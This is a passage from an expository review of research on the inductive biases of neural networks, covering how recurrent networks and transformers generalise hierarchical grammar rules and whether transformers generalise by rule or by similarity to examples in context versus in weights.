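Part of the difference between LSTMs and GRUs may come from whether their memory is bounded, which has no obvious connection with grammar. Bounding the LSTM's memory as in a GRU raised its score on question formation from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54. An unbounded memory makes it easier to count words, which could make a rule about word order easier to learn. The random seed also mattered a great deal, as simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90.

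Only the tree-structured network generalized hierarchically on both tasks. It combines word vectors into phrase vectors, and those into vectors for larger phrases, following a grammatical analysis that the experimenters supply. Both the tree structure and the correct analysis were necessary, since neither bracketed text nor a tree with the wrong phrases had the same effect. The network's bias was still preferential, in the sense of the first section, because when the training data unambiguously supported the linear rule, the network learned that rule as accurately as it learned the hierarchical one.

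Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, repeated the two tasks with small encoder–decoder transformers and added two more. The negation task is to insert "not" before the main verb, and the held-out sentences begin with another clause, as in "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". The reflexive task is to translate a sentence into logical notation. In "The boy by the king sees himself", "himself" refers to the boy under the hierarchical rule and to the king under the linear rule.

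The transformers followed the linear rule on all four tasks, though not on every reflexive sentence. Their median first-word accuracy on questions was 0.03%, lower than that of any recurrent network in the study, and it hardly varied across ten seeds. LSTMs without attention did better on reflexives, with a median of 65.8% hierarchical answers. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed on grammar tests because of massive training data rather than a bias in the architecture. But they tested transformers under only one training objective and ended training early, when performance stopped improving.

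### Training for longer and on every token

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training long after the network had fitted the training data perfectly, and hierarchical generalisation then emerged. This delayed generalisation is called "grokking". DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, list approximate first-word accuracies from that work of 0.34 and, with the long training, 0.92.

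Murty and colleagues had also changed the objective, training a transformer to predict every token of the input and output, as in ordinary language modelling. The earlier encoder–decoder networks had learned to predict only the output. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) separated the two changes in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* by training transformers from scratch on the same data with five objectives, each for the same number of steps.

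Take the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question. With the full stop and the marker, the statement takes up 11 tokens and the question 10. The language modelling loss covers all 21:

L = −Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

In sequence-to-sequence training, an encoder–decoder receives the statement and the sum runs only from i = 12 to 21. Prefix language modelling uses the same shorter sum, but with the single network used in ordinary language modelling. Of the other two objectives, one trains the network to choose the right auxiliary from a list, and the other trains it to fill in blanks where an auxiliary might go.

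Besides the two English tasks, Ahuja and colleagues used German questions, passive sentences and a simplified agreement task. In the agreement task, the network is given "my zebra by the yaks" and should assign a higher probability to "swims" than to "swim". Nearly all the networks had close to 100% accuracy on sentences like those in training. Only language modelling consistently led to high accuracy on the held-out sentences of all five tasks. Networks trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions and tense reinflection, where some of the five runs reached 100%.

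Prefix language modelling is the most informative comparison, because it can use the same network as language modelling and differs only in leaving the statement out of the loss. Under the default settings, it did much worse than language modelling on English questions. With twelve layers, it averaged 60%, and three of five runs were perfect. On German questions and passives, it matched language modelling in some settings. So including the statement in the loss makes hierarchical generalisation more reliable, but networks can sometimes generalise hierarchically without it.

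High accuracy on tense reinflection can also be misleading. In "my zebra by the yaks", the subject is also the first noun, so a network that matches the main verb to the first noun would score 100% without identifying any phrases. Ahuja and colleagues checked for this on the agreement task by scoring every verb, including those inside relative clauses. A first-noun rule gets all the verbs right in only 33% of the test sentences, and the language models did substantially better. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the sequence-to-sequence networks, which had scored well on tense reinflection, were not generalising hierarchically. McCoy and colleagues also scored only the main verb, so a first-noun rule could explain their tree-structured network's score of 0.94 too, though not its results on questions.

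### Why predicting the statement might help

The copied sentences may be one reason. McCoy and colleagues note that the question data include statements such as "my zebras by the yak do read". To predict "do", a network must connect it to "zebras" and ignore "yak". If the loss covers only the output, the network already has the whole statement and only has to copy "do". Language modelling would therefore provide indirect evidence for phrases. This can't be the full explanation, because language modelling also did well on the tense data, which contain no present-tense sentences of this kind.

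Ahuja and colleagues propose a broader explanation based on simplicity. The linear rule looks simpler if the only task is to pick an auxiliary, but a learner that models whole sentences has to describe all their regularities, and phrases may be the shortest way to do so. To test this, they wrote several grammars that generate the training sentences of the agreement task and scored each grammar G on the data D:

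log P(G | D) = log P(G) + log P(D | G) + constant

The first term on the right measures simplicity, and every additional category in a grammar at least halves P(G). The second term measures fit. A linear grammar, which builds sentences strictly from left to right, has to repeat its noun phrase rules everywhere a noun phrase can occur, so it grows faster than a hierarchical one as sentences become more varied. Ahuja and colleagues compared a dataset with 120 sentence types and one with 12. A sentence type is a sequence of word classes, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. Each cell below gives simplicity, fit and their sum, and higher (less negative) values are better.

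| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367, −639, −1,006 | −169, −34, −203 |
| Linear | −619, −616, −1,235 | −190, −30, −220 |
| Any word class may follow any other | −58, −2,297, −2,355 | −51, −121, −172 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567, −574, −5,141 | −281, −30, −311 |

With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the linear one but is so much simpler that it scores far better overall. With 12 types, the best-scoring grammar lets any word class follow any other, so it has no agreement rule. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each dataset showed a matching pattern. They chose the right main verb almost always after training on the 120-type data and about half the time after training on the 12-type data.

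This is a correlation across two datasets, and any theory in which variety helps would predict the same result. Ahuja and colleagues also do not claim that the transformers contain such grammars. The experiment does show that the data had an effect, since the number of sentences, architecture and objective were the same.

*Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) also traces the outcome to the data. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the effect of how deeply clauses are nested. When a clause comes between the subject and the verb, the nearest noun is often a bad guide to the verb's form. DuSell and Cotterell list a first-word accuracy of about 0.84 for the transformers in Qin and colleagues' study, which were also trained for a very long time.

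### Both rules inside one network

The delay in generalisation could mean that a network replaces one rule with the other. Ahuja and colleagues looked for each rule by switching off some of a trained transformer's 48 attention heads while leaving its weights unchanged. To find a hierarchical subnetwork, they used 100 held-out sentences with the correct answers to choose which heads to keep. To find a linear one, they kept a set of heads that fitted the training data but failed on those sentences.

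After 15,000 training steps, a network with 30% accuracy on held-out questions contained a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule, with 100% accuracy, and another that followed the linear rule, with 0%. The linear subnetwork was detectable from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both remained for the rest of training, even as the whole network came to mostly follow the hierarchical rule. A network with a low score may therefore have already learned the hierarchical rule in a subnetwork that does not yet control its output.

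Selecting heads with labelled examples could in principle create a rule instead of finding one. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, which is evidence against this, although a trained network has far more useful parts to select from. More convincingly, when Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 in the training set, they could not find a linear subnetwork with any of 128 search settings. Nor did they find a hierarchical subnetwork after adding examples that fitted only the linear rule. They found neither subnetwork in transformers with one head per layer, even though these generalised fairly well, so the two-subnetwork account does not fit every transformer.

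### Adding a stack to the transformer

Long training and a suitable objective are indirect ways to give a model a preference for hierarchical rules. DuSell and Cotterell tried a more direct way that does not require anyone to supply the phrase structure. They gave the network a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. This suits nested phrases because the network can store an unfinished subject, process the clause inside it, then retrieve the subject and match it with its verb.

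A neural network needs a stack that changes smoothly, so that training can adjust it. At every token, the simpler version assigns probabilities to adding a vector, leaving the stack alone and removing the top vector, then blends the three results. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the new top is 0.7 times the new vector plus 0.2 times the old top plus 0.1 times the vector below it. A more elaborate version, the nondeterministic stack, tracks many possible action sequences and weights them, so the model doesn't have to settle on one analysis of a sentence while processing it. DuSell and Cotterell replaced ordinary attention with these stacks in one or two of a transformer's five layers.

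They trained models of about 200,000 parameters from scratch with the language modelling objective until validation loss stopped improving. Their main measure was the probability of producing the entire correct output, which is much stricter than first-word accuracy. On English questions, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer produced the full hierarchical answer 32% of the time on average, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. It produced the full linear answer 2% of the time.

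The ordinary transformer's results show why the stricter measure matters. It began the question with the correct auxiliary 64.5% of the time, which suggests a hierarchical rule, but it produced the full hierarchical question only 0.5% of the time and the full linear one 11.2% of the time. Besides choosing the right auxiliary to move, the network has to reproduce the rest of the sentence, leaving out only that auxiliary.

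The 32% is the best case among their tasks, and it is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. On German questions, the same architecture always chose the right first word but completed only 0.4% of the questions correctly, and on passives it completed almost none. On a version of tense reinflection, it raised the share of outputs that fully matched the hierarchical rule from 14.5% to 41.6%, but 52.1% still matched the linear rule. Adding a second such layer helped on some measures and hurt on others. A stack makes the hierarchical rule easier to learn, but how much easier depends on the task.

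### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained encoder–decoder transformers on sentence transformations that fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule. In the results that DuSell and Cotterell reproduce, mT5 chose the right auxiliary in 100% of held-out German questions and mBART in 82%. On English passives, T5, mT5 and BART moved the right noun every time, and mBART did so 80% of the time. Transformers that Mueller and colleagues trained from scratch generalised linearly, as Petty and Frank's did.

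These models were fine-tuned with the same sequence-to-sequence objective that had usually led transformers trained from scratch to the linear rule, so pretraining had evidently changed how they generalized from the same kind of data. Their preference for the hierarchical rule is an inductive bias relative to the fine-tuning data, but it may not be one relative to the pretraining text. Large text collections contain questions whose subjects include relative clauses, so the models may have learned the hierarchical rule from direct examples and then applied it.

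The type of pretraining text also matters. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) compared Wikipedia with transcripts of speech to children. Both gave encoder–decoder transformers a hierarchical bias, but according to Ahuja and colleagues' summary, the transcripts did so with orders of magnitude less text.

### Pretraining on as much text as a child hears

An experimenter has to control the pretraining text to find out whether pretraining can create the preference without direct examples. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained transformers, LSTMs and simpler statistical models from scratch on 10 to 100 million words. They estimate that a child hears roughly 10 to 50 million words by the age of five. Most of the training text was transcribed speech, and in one version they removed every sentence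 they counted as direct evidence for the rules under test.

The benchmark has pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. It covers question formation and three other kinds of rule. Binding rules determine whom "herself" can refer to. Island rules forbid moving a question word out of certain phrases, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?". Contraction rules determine when "want to" can become "wanna". The table gives the transformers' average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. The rows for up to 50 million words used training text with the direct evidence removed, and the other two rows used unfiltered text.

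| Training text | Questions | Binding | Islands | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7 | 52.8 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| 30 million words | 54.7 | 57.6 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| 50 million words | 53.8 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 84.9 |
| 100 million words | 51.9 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 92.1 |
| GPT-2 (40 gigabytes) | 78.7 | 77.5 | 95.1 | 43.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers were above chance on all four kinds with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. The result for question formation is weak. Accuracy fell slightly as the amount of text grew, and was indistinguishable from chance at 100 million words. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four scored 60.7% on the filtered 10 million words, more than the transformer. This model has no access to phrases, so some of the pairs must be distinguishable by local word sequences alone. For example, "Did the man who read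 the book will leave?" contains the unusual sequence "the book will leave".

This test also requires less than the original task, because the model only compares finished questions and never has to derive one from a statement. In an older study that Yang and colleagues cite, children had to produce or act out sentences, and they improved from 38% to 80% on question formation between ages three and five. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the transformers at these sizes show no such improvement.

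Removing the direct evidence had no consistent effect. On questions, the transformer scored 55.7% without it and 55.0% with it at 10 million words, and 53.8% without it and 54.1% with it at 50 million. The models with both kinds of evidence had barely learned the rule, so these scores do not show that indirect evidence is enough to learn it. The results for islands are better support for learning from indirect evidence.

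Yang and colleagues then tried three added biases on the 10-million-word text:

- They trained the network for 2,000 steps on overlapping brackets before the text, following the method of Hu and colleagues described in the previous section.
- They trained attention to follow the grammatical links between words, using an automatic analysis of each sentence. The architecture is known as a tree-planted transformer.
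- They made attention favour recent words at first and relaxed this over ten passes through the data, imitating a child's growing working memory.

The recency bias subtracts rᵗ · d from the attention score of a word d positions back, where t is the pass number and r = 0.6. On pass 1, a word ten positions back loses 6 points, which divides its weight relative to the current word by e⁶, or about 400. On pass 5, it loses about 0.8 points, which divides its weight by about 2.2.

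Attention trained on grammatical links gave the best results on three general grammar benchmarks, followed by the recency bias. On the poverty-of-the-stimulus benchmark, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The grammatical links helped most with questions and binding, and brackets combined with the recency bias helped with islands. These results suggest that a bias can improve grammar in general without helping with the particular rules in this debate. Yang and colleagues tested only one setting of each bias on one small transformer, so stronger versions might have a different effect.

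### Carrying the preference into another language

If a network learns in one language that verbs agree with their subjects, it might apply the rule to a second language where the data are ambiguous. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with transformers the size of GPT-2 small. They trained each on 50 million tokens of English, German, Russian or Japanese Wikipedia text. In one condition, half of that text consisted of disambiguating sentences, which have another noun between subject and verb and at least one embedded clause. In the other, they removed all such evidence. They then trained every network on 50 million tokens of ambiguous English, freezing the transformer layers so that only the token and position vectors could change.

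The test used pairs of English sentences, such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" and the same sentence with "plays". The table shows percentage accuracy on the larger of two benchmarks, averaged over three seeds.

| First language | No evidence in first language | With evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
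| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | 0.5 |

The English row is the reference for the others because its first and second languages are the same. Even in English, direct evidence raised accuracy by only 5.5 points, leaving it much closer to chance than to perfect accuracy. The gain was about a third as large for German and about a tenth as large for Japanese, and the Japanese effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On a benchmark of 130 natural sentence pairs, only the English gain was clear, and the German average was lower with direct evidence than without it.

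Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave every word in the second stage a new token. When both stages used English, the grammar stayed the same, but the network had to learn a new vector for every word. The gain from evidence in English fell from 5.5 points to 0.8, and no language retained a clear effect. When the two stages shared 1,000 tokens, the English gain was 5.8 points.

So the networks had not stored the agreement rule in a form they could apply to any new vocabulary. The frozen layers apparently cannot place new tokens without some familiar ones for reference. Freezing may increase this dependence, since the layers could not adjust to the new vectors. The disambiguating sentences were also longer and more complex than those they replaced, so the small gains might come partly from practice with complex text rather than from the agreement rule.

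### Teaching the same transformations in a prompt

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) taught pretrained models the transformations through examples in the prompt (*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*). According to Ahuja and colleagues, the results varied widely between models, which Mueller and colleagues attributed to the composition of the training data. Models trained on code generalised better.

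A prompted model has already seen a lot of English, so only the examples in the prompt are ambiguous. It can recognise that the task is to form English questions and use what it knows, or it can continue a pattern in the word order. The variation suggests that a model that learned English in pretraining won't necessarily apply English grammar to a task defined by examples. Training on code might help because code consists of nested blocks and brackets, much like the symbolic languages in the previous section. The link is only suggestive, because the models may also differ in other ways.

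Those models date from before 2025. Yang and colleagues tested a much newer one, GPT-5.4, on their sentence pairs, and it scored above 90% on all nine sentence types. This shows that a current model can distinguish the correct forms from the incorrect ones, but it doesn't show which rule the model would infer from ambiguous examples in a prompt.

### Architecture, objective, data and training length

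The early studies attributed the preference for linear rules to the architecture, which was recurrent in one study and a transformer in the other. Ahuja and colleagues also trained a two-layer GRU, a recurrent network, on question formation. Like transformers, it generalised hierarchically when trained with language modelling and linearly when trained with a sequence-to-sequence objective. Much of the apparent effect of architecture therefore came from the training objective. Architecture does have a clear effect when it builds in a structure for phrases. This effect was strong when experimenters also supplied the correct phrases, and moderate when the network had a stack and had to find the phrases itself.

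For models trained from scratch, the evidence for the objective is the strongest of the four, because Ahuja and colleagues also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads under the other objectives. On English questions, none of these settings matched the 76% that language modelling reached. The objective's effect still depends on the data. With only 12 sentence types, language modelling led to no preference for either rule, and changing the number of layers did not help. In pretrained models, the data probably matter even more, since the text can contain direct examples of the hierarchical rule as well as indirect evidence for it.

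Training length has a more limited effect. With long training, transformers with the language modelling objective moved from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, but those with the other objectives did not do so reliably in the same number of steps. Murty and colleagues found that deeper transformers often failed to make the change even with language modelling. No one has yet explained why models adopt the hierarchical rule so late. Even with all four factors fixed, some of Ahuja and colleagues' runs reached 100% on held-out questions and others did not.

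## Generalising by rule or by similarity to examples

The syntax experiments gave networks a choice between two rules. A learner can also generalise without a rule, by giving a new item the label of the known examples it most resembles. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalisation, as opposed to rule-based, and have found both in people. A transformer can draw on examples stored in its weights or given in its prompt. Whether small transformers generalised by rule or by similarity has depended on which of these held the examples.

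### The partial exposure test

Dasgupta and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes generalising by rule from generalising by similarity to examples. Each item has two features. The first, A or B, determines the label, and the second, W or X, is irrelevant. The learner receives three of the four combinations and must label the fourth, BX. In one version, the first feature is colour, the second is shape, and the labels are made-up words.

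| Combination | Item | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AX | Purple circle | fep |
| AW | Purple diamond | fep |
| BW | Green diamond | dax |
| BX (test) | Green circle | ? |

A rule learner looks for the fewest features that fit the examples. Shape alone does not fit, because one diamond is a fep and the other a dax. Colour alone fits all three examples, so the rule learner labels the green circle a dax, as people usually do. A similarity learner compares the green circle with each example on both features. The green circle matches the purple circle in shape and the green diamond in colour. These two examples are equally close to it and have different labels, so the similarity learner chooses each label about half the time.

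The 50% is approximate. Suppose that each differing feature cuts similarity to a fifth. The green circle then has a similarity of 0.2 to the purple circle, 0.2 to the green diamond and 0.04 to the purple diamond. A learner that adds these up by label gets 0.24 for "fep" and 0.20 for "dax", so it answers "dax" 45% of the time. If the green diamond appears twice, to make both labels equally common, the learner answers "dax" 62.5% of the time.

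A score near 50% could also mean that the learner never picked up on colour, so Dasgupta and colleagues added two comparison conditions. Without the purple circle, no training item is a circle, and both kinds of learner should answer "dax". They call this the zero-shot condition. Without the purple diamond, colour and shape predict the label equally well, and any departure from 50% reveals a preference for one feature. They measure exemplar bias as a difference in accuracy on the test item:

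exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial exposure accuracy

A perfect rule learner scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a similarity learner scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small LSTM to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The network's accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% with partial exposure, a bias of 0.54. The second accuracy is below 50% because the network learned the word more easily than the sentiment. When the word and the sentiment predicted the label equally well, the network followed sentiment only 19.7% of the time.

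Convolutional networks trained on photographs of faces had a similar weakness. One of them recognised blond men as men 75% of the time when its training set had no blond people, but only 60% of the time when the set included blond women but no blond men. The photographs of blond women were consistent with what the network would have learned without them.

### Examples in the weights and examples in the context

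All of those networks learned the examples by changing their weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to transformers that had the examples either in their weights or in their context. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, with random variation around a typical value. The transformer received twelve labelled items followed by a query, which it had to label.

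The researchers trained the network on AX, AW and BW with fixed labels, so that it would store these examples in its weights, and filled the context with uninformative items. In all ten runs, the network always gave BX the label of B, as a rule learner would.

The researchers first trained a network to use examples in its context. Each training sequence contained three kinds of item, each shown four times, and a query of one of those kinds. Each kind had a label chosen anew for that sequence. The network could solve this task either by applying a rule or by comparing the query with the examples. When the researchers put AX, AW and BW in the context, the network chose the labels of A and B equally often for BX. The context also contained a third label with its own examples, so random guessing would have spread the answers over all three labels. Adding layers, attention heads or classes did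 not make the network more rule-based.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a transformer on partial exposure sequences in which the correct label for BX was always that of B. On new sequences, with other items in the roles of A, B, W and X, it followed the rule every time. The architecture therefore allows rule-based generalisation from context, and training can reverse the default bias towards similarity.

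The two networks also had different training, which may explain part of the contrast between weights and context. In the sequences that taught the network to use its context, the query always had close matches, so copying the label of the nearest match always worked. The result for weights also conflicts with the earlier finding that the LSTM and the image networks, which learned in their weights too, leaned towards similarity. One possible reason is that Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave each feature its own part of the input, whereas a network has to infer the sentiment of a review from its text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dasgupta and colleagues found an intermediate bias in small feedforward networks even when each feature was a single input number. We therefore can't conclude that neural networks in general learn rules in their weights.

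### Pretrained language models

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues also ran the test on language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, using colour and shape words and made-up labels. Every prompt ended with a blue triangle for the model to label. They repeated the examples in each prompt six times in shuffled order.

| Condition | Examples in the prompt | Answer by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A red triangle is hib, a blue square is fep | None |
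| Colour decides | The same, and a red square is hib | fep |
| Shape decides | The same, and a red square is fep | hib |

The control is necessary because a language model may already favour one feature, as the 70-billion-parameter model favoured colour. The measure of rule use is how much more often the model follows the deciding feature than it does in the control. For example, a model that goes by colour in 60% of control prompts and in 80% of prompts where colour decides would score 0.2. A pure similarity learner would score about 0, because the red square has nothing in common with the blue triangle.

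The largest model scored above zero for both colour and shape, so its in-context learning was partly rule-based. The 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and the smallest behaved almost exactly like a similarity learner. A bias towards common labels cannot explain the rule-based behaviour, because the rule's answer is the rarer label in both conditions.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many sparse rules, in which only a few features matter, and that only large models learn this structure. Their experiment with rule-based training shows that data can make a model generalise by rule, but not that ordinary text does. Three model sizes from 2022 are also weak evidence for a trend and little basis for predicting what current models would do.

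The larger gap is that they never tested how the pretrained models generalise from examples learned in their weights. That would have required control over the training data and retraining at full scale. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites the work as evidence that transformers generalise differently from the two sources. The work shows this for small transformers, but it tested pretrained models only on examples in context. We don't know whether a 70-billion-parameter model would be more or less rule-based when generalising from its weights than from its context. Fine-tuning such a model on AX, AW and BW would take less compute than retraining, though it would test fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) later compared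 prompting and fine-tuning in large pretrained models, but on other tasks.

### Data that make a transformer use its context

A bias in how a network uses its context matters only if the network uses that context. When the same labels recur throughout training, a network can instead answer from associations stored in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied how training data affect whether a network relies on its context or its weights.

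They trained the network on sequences of handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each sequence had eight labelled drawings and a query, and each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from training. In the other sequences, they chose the characters at random, so the context rarely helped.

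Two tests separated in-context learning from in-weights learning. The in-context test used characters from outside the training set, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context.

In-context learning emerged only when the data were bursty and had many classes. Increasing the number of classes from 100 characters to 1,600 strengthened it and weakened in-weights learning, and adding rotated and mirrored versions to reach 12,800 continued both trends. Giving each character several possible labels also favoured in-context learning, as did using drawings by different people, which makes a character harder to memorise.

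When all characters were equally common, the networks could either store classes in their weights or learn new ones from context, but not both. Word frequencies in real language roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the item of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/rᵏ, with k close to 1. With 12,800 classes and k = 1, the most common class makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%. Networks trained on this distribution learned the ten most common classes in their weights and still learned new ones from context. In-context learning declined when k was larger.

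In-context learning also depended on architecture. Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs of matching size on the same sequences, and none did better than chance at it in an extensive search over training settings. Transformers also failed when the data had the wrong properties. As described in the first section, a bias can need both a particular architecture and particular training data.

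### In-context learning can fade

Chan, Santoro and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps on bursty sequences only. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. Every training sequence contained the answer, so the network could have kept using in-context learning.

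The change is the reverse of the grokking described in the previous section. A developer who watched only the training loss would not notice it.

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading of in-context learning. Training on more classes slowed it, and a Zipf distribution over classes with k = 1 delayed it considerably, but with k = 2 in-context learning never appeared. The most effective remedy was a moderate penalty on the squared size of the weights, which prevented the decline for the whole of training but left little or no in-weights learning. Applying the penalty only to the attention layers did not help, but applying it to the feedforward layers or the image encoder did. This fits earlier evidence that the feedforward layers store much of what a transformer memorises.

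Fading also requires something the model can memorise. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), each of about 410 million training contexts had its own assignment of labels, far too many to store in the weights. The paper therefore had to use a different set-up to study fading.

Singh, Chan and colleagues also replaced the drawings with clusters of token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, and in-context learning faded even sooner. But the task was still to match labels to items, and they did not test large language models themselves. Text has a vast number of rare items and a skewed distribution, both of which delay fading, and they suggest this may be why no one had observed it in a large language model.

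### How the two strategies share a network

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines why in-context learning appears at all if the network later stops using it. The experiments used a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Its context held two labelled drawings, one of which showed the same character as the query.

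They first found that the later strategy was not pure in-weights learning. Suppose that one character had label 24 throughout training and another had label 25. A test sequence swaps the labels and then presents the first character as the query. A network that uses the pairing in its context answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24. The network mostly answered 25 early in training and 24 at the end. Yet when the correct label was missing from the context, its accuracy was barely above chance. With that label present, even next to the wrong drawing, accuracy reached 98.7%. The network had stored the association in its weights but could use it only to choose between labels in the context.

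Both strategies use the same second layer, which copies the right label from the context to the output, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer's heads add information about the preceding drawing to each label, so that the second layer can select the label whose drawing matches the query. Later, these heads attend to the label itself, and the second layer selects the label that training associated with the query.

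To confirm this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network. This hardly changed the behaviour of versions from after the initial learning phase. They also trained a new network on sequences that only in-context learning could solve. It learned very slowly from random weights, but quickly when they supplied the finished second layer. So in-context learning appears early because it shares the second layer with the strategy that eventually replaces it, and fades because the two need the first layer to do different things.

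This account led to a way to prevent the fading. In the original data, the query and the matching drawing in the context were usually by different people. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar competition in another two-layer transformer. Training changed its weights mainly along four directions, three of which serve in-context learning and one of which recalls memorised pairs. Only in-context learning worked on the rare part of the data.

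### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the timing without referring to circuits. They trained transformers on sequences from D tasks, such as drawing balls from D urns with different mixtures of colours, and compared the transformers' predictions with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, M, is ideal if each sequence comes from one of the D training tasks, and the generalising predictor, G, is ideal if each sequence could come from any task of that type. In their classification task, M corresponds to in-weights learning and G to in-context learning.

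M fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of M are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is M's advantage in average loss and ΔK its extra complexity, which they estimate from how far standard compression programs can shrink each predictor's code and data. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence accumulates, and a third constant, included in ΔK here, sets how heavily complexity counts. The network's prediction should then be a mixture of M and G, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M. Early in training N is small, so ΔK dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the better fit of M takes over. The score for grammars in the previous section weighed simplicity against fit in the same way.

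Setting η to zero gives the point at which M overtakes G:

N* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple N*, the point at which the change happens. Adding tasks raises ΔK and lowers ΔL, so N* grows more than proportionally with D, and the transformers behaved consistently with this. With so many tasks that M and G make nearly the same predictions, N* can become practically infinite, and the generalising strategy then never fades.

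With three fitted constants per setting, the formula matched the networks' predictions with correlations of about 0.97 in two of the three tasks and 92% agreement in the third. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet extended it beyond sequences from the training tasks. They also found that wider feedforward layers led to more memorisation, whereas Singh, Chan and colleagues found that longer token vectors slowed the fading. Both changes make a network bigger, so size alone does not predict which strategy it will end up with.

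### Learning which features matter

The partial exposure test measures which feature a learner uses to assign one set of labels. Children also generalise across words. Once they know that balls are round and blocks are square, they come to expect a new noun to name things that share a shape. Psychologists call such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis.

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small transformers form an overhypothesis. The models had 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters and learned from scratch on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". In the main condition, each of 32 nouns always appeared with the same shape word ("mundi" for "blicket"), while the colour and texture words varied. Given a noun from training and two shape words, every model assigned the higher probability to the correct one. For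 new nouns, accuracy was 50–52%.

The main test cannot support the conclusion that the models failed to form the overhypothesis, because it gave no example of the new noun and both options were shape words. A child who knew that nouns go with shapes would still not know which shape a "zull" has, and would score 50%. The perfect score on trained nouns also overstates what the models could retrieve. When they could produce any word, the models from four of the five random seeds never ranked the correct shape word first.

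In a smaller but more informative test, Cacioli put one sentence about a "zull", a new noun, in the context and then asked about zulls. The average rank of the correct shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example had made its shape word more likely in general, without linking it to "zull".

Another condition suggested that the models relied on sentence patterns. Some nouns went with a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, and appeared in their own type of sentence. The models chose the correct texture word 98–100% of the time when the test included that sentence pattern, but only 14–24% of the time when it gave just the noun. Cacioli acknowledges that such rigid sentences may encourage models to rely on the pattern.

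The new nouns' token vectors had also received no training, and the models' internal representations of them were almost identical. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they gave every word a new token. The one-sentence result could therefore mean that the models had no overhypothesis, or only that they could not tell one new noun from another.

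## Choosing between two features that predict the label equally well

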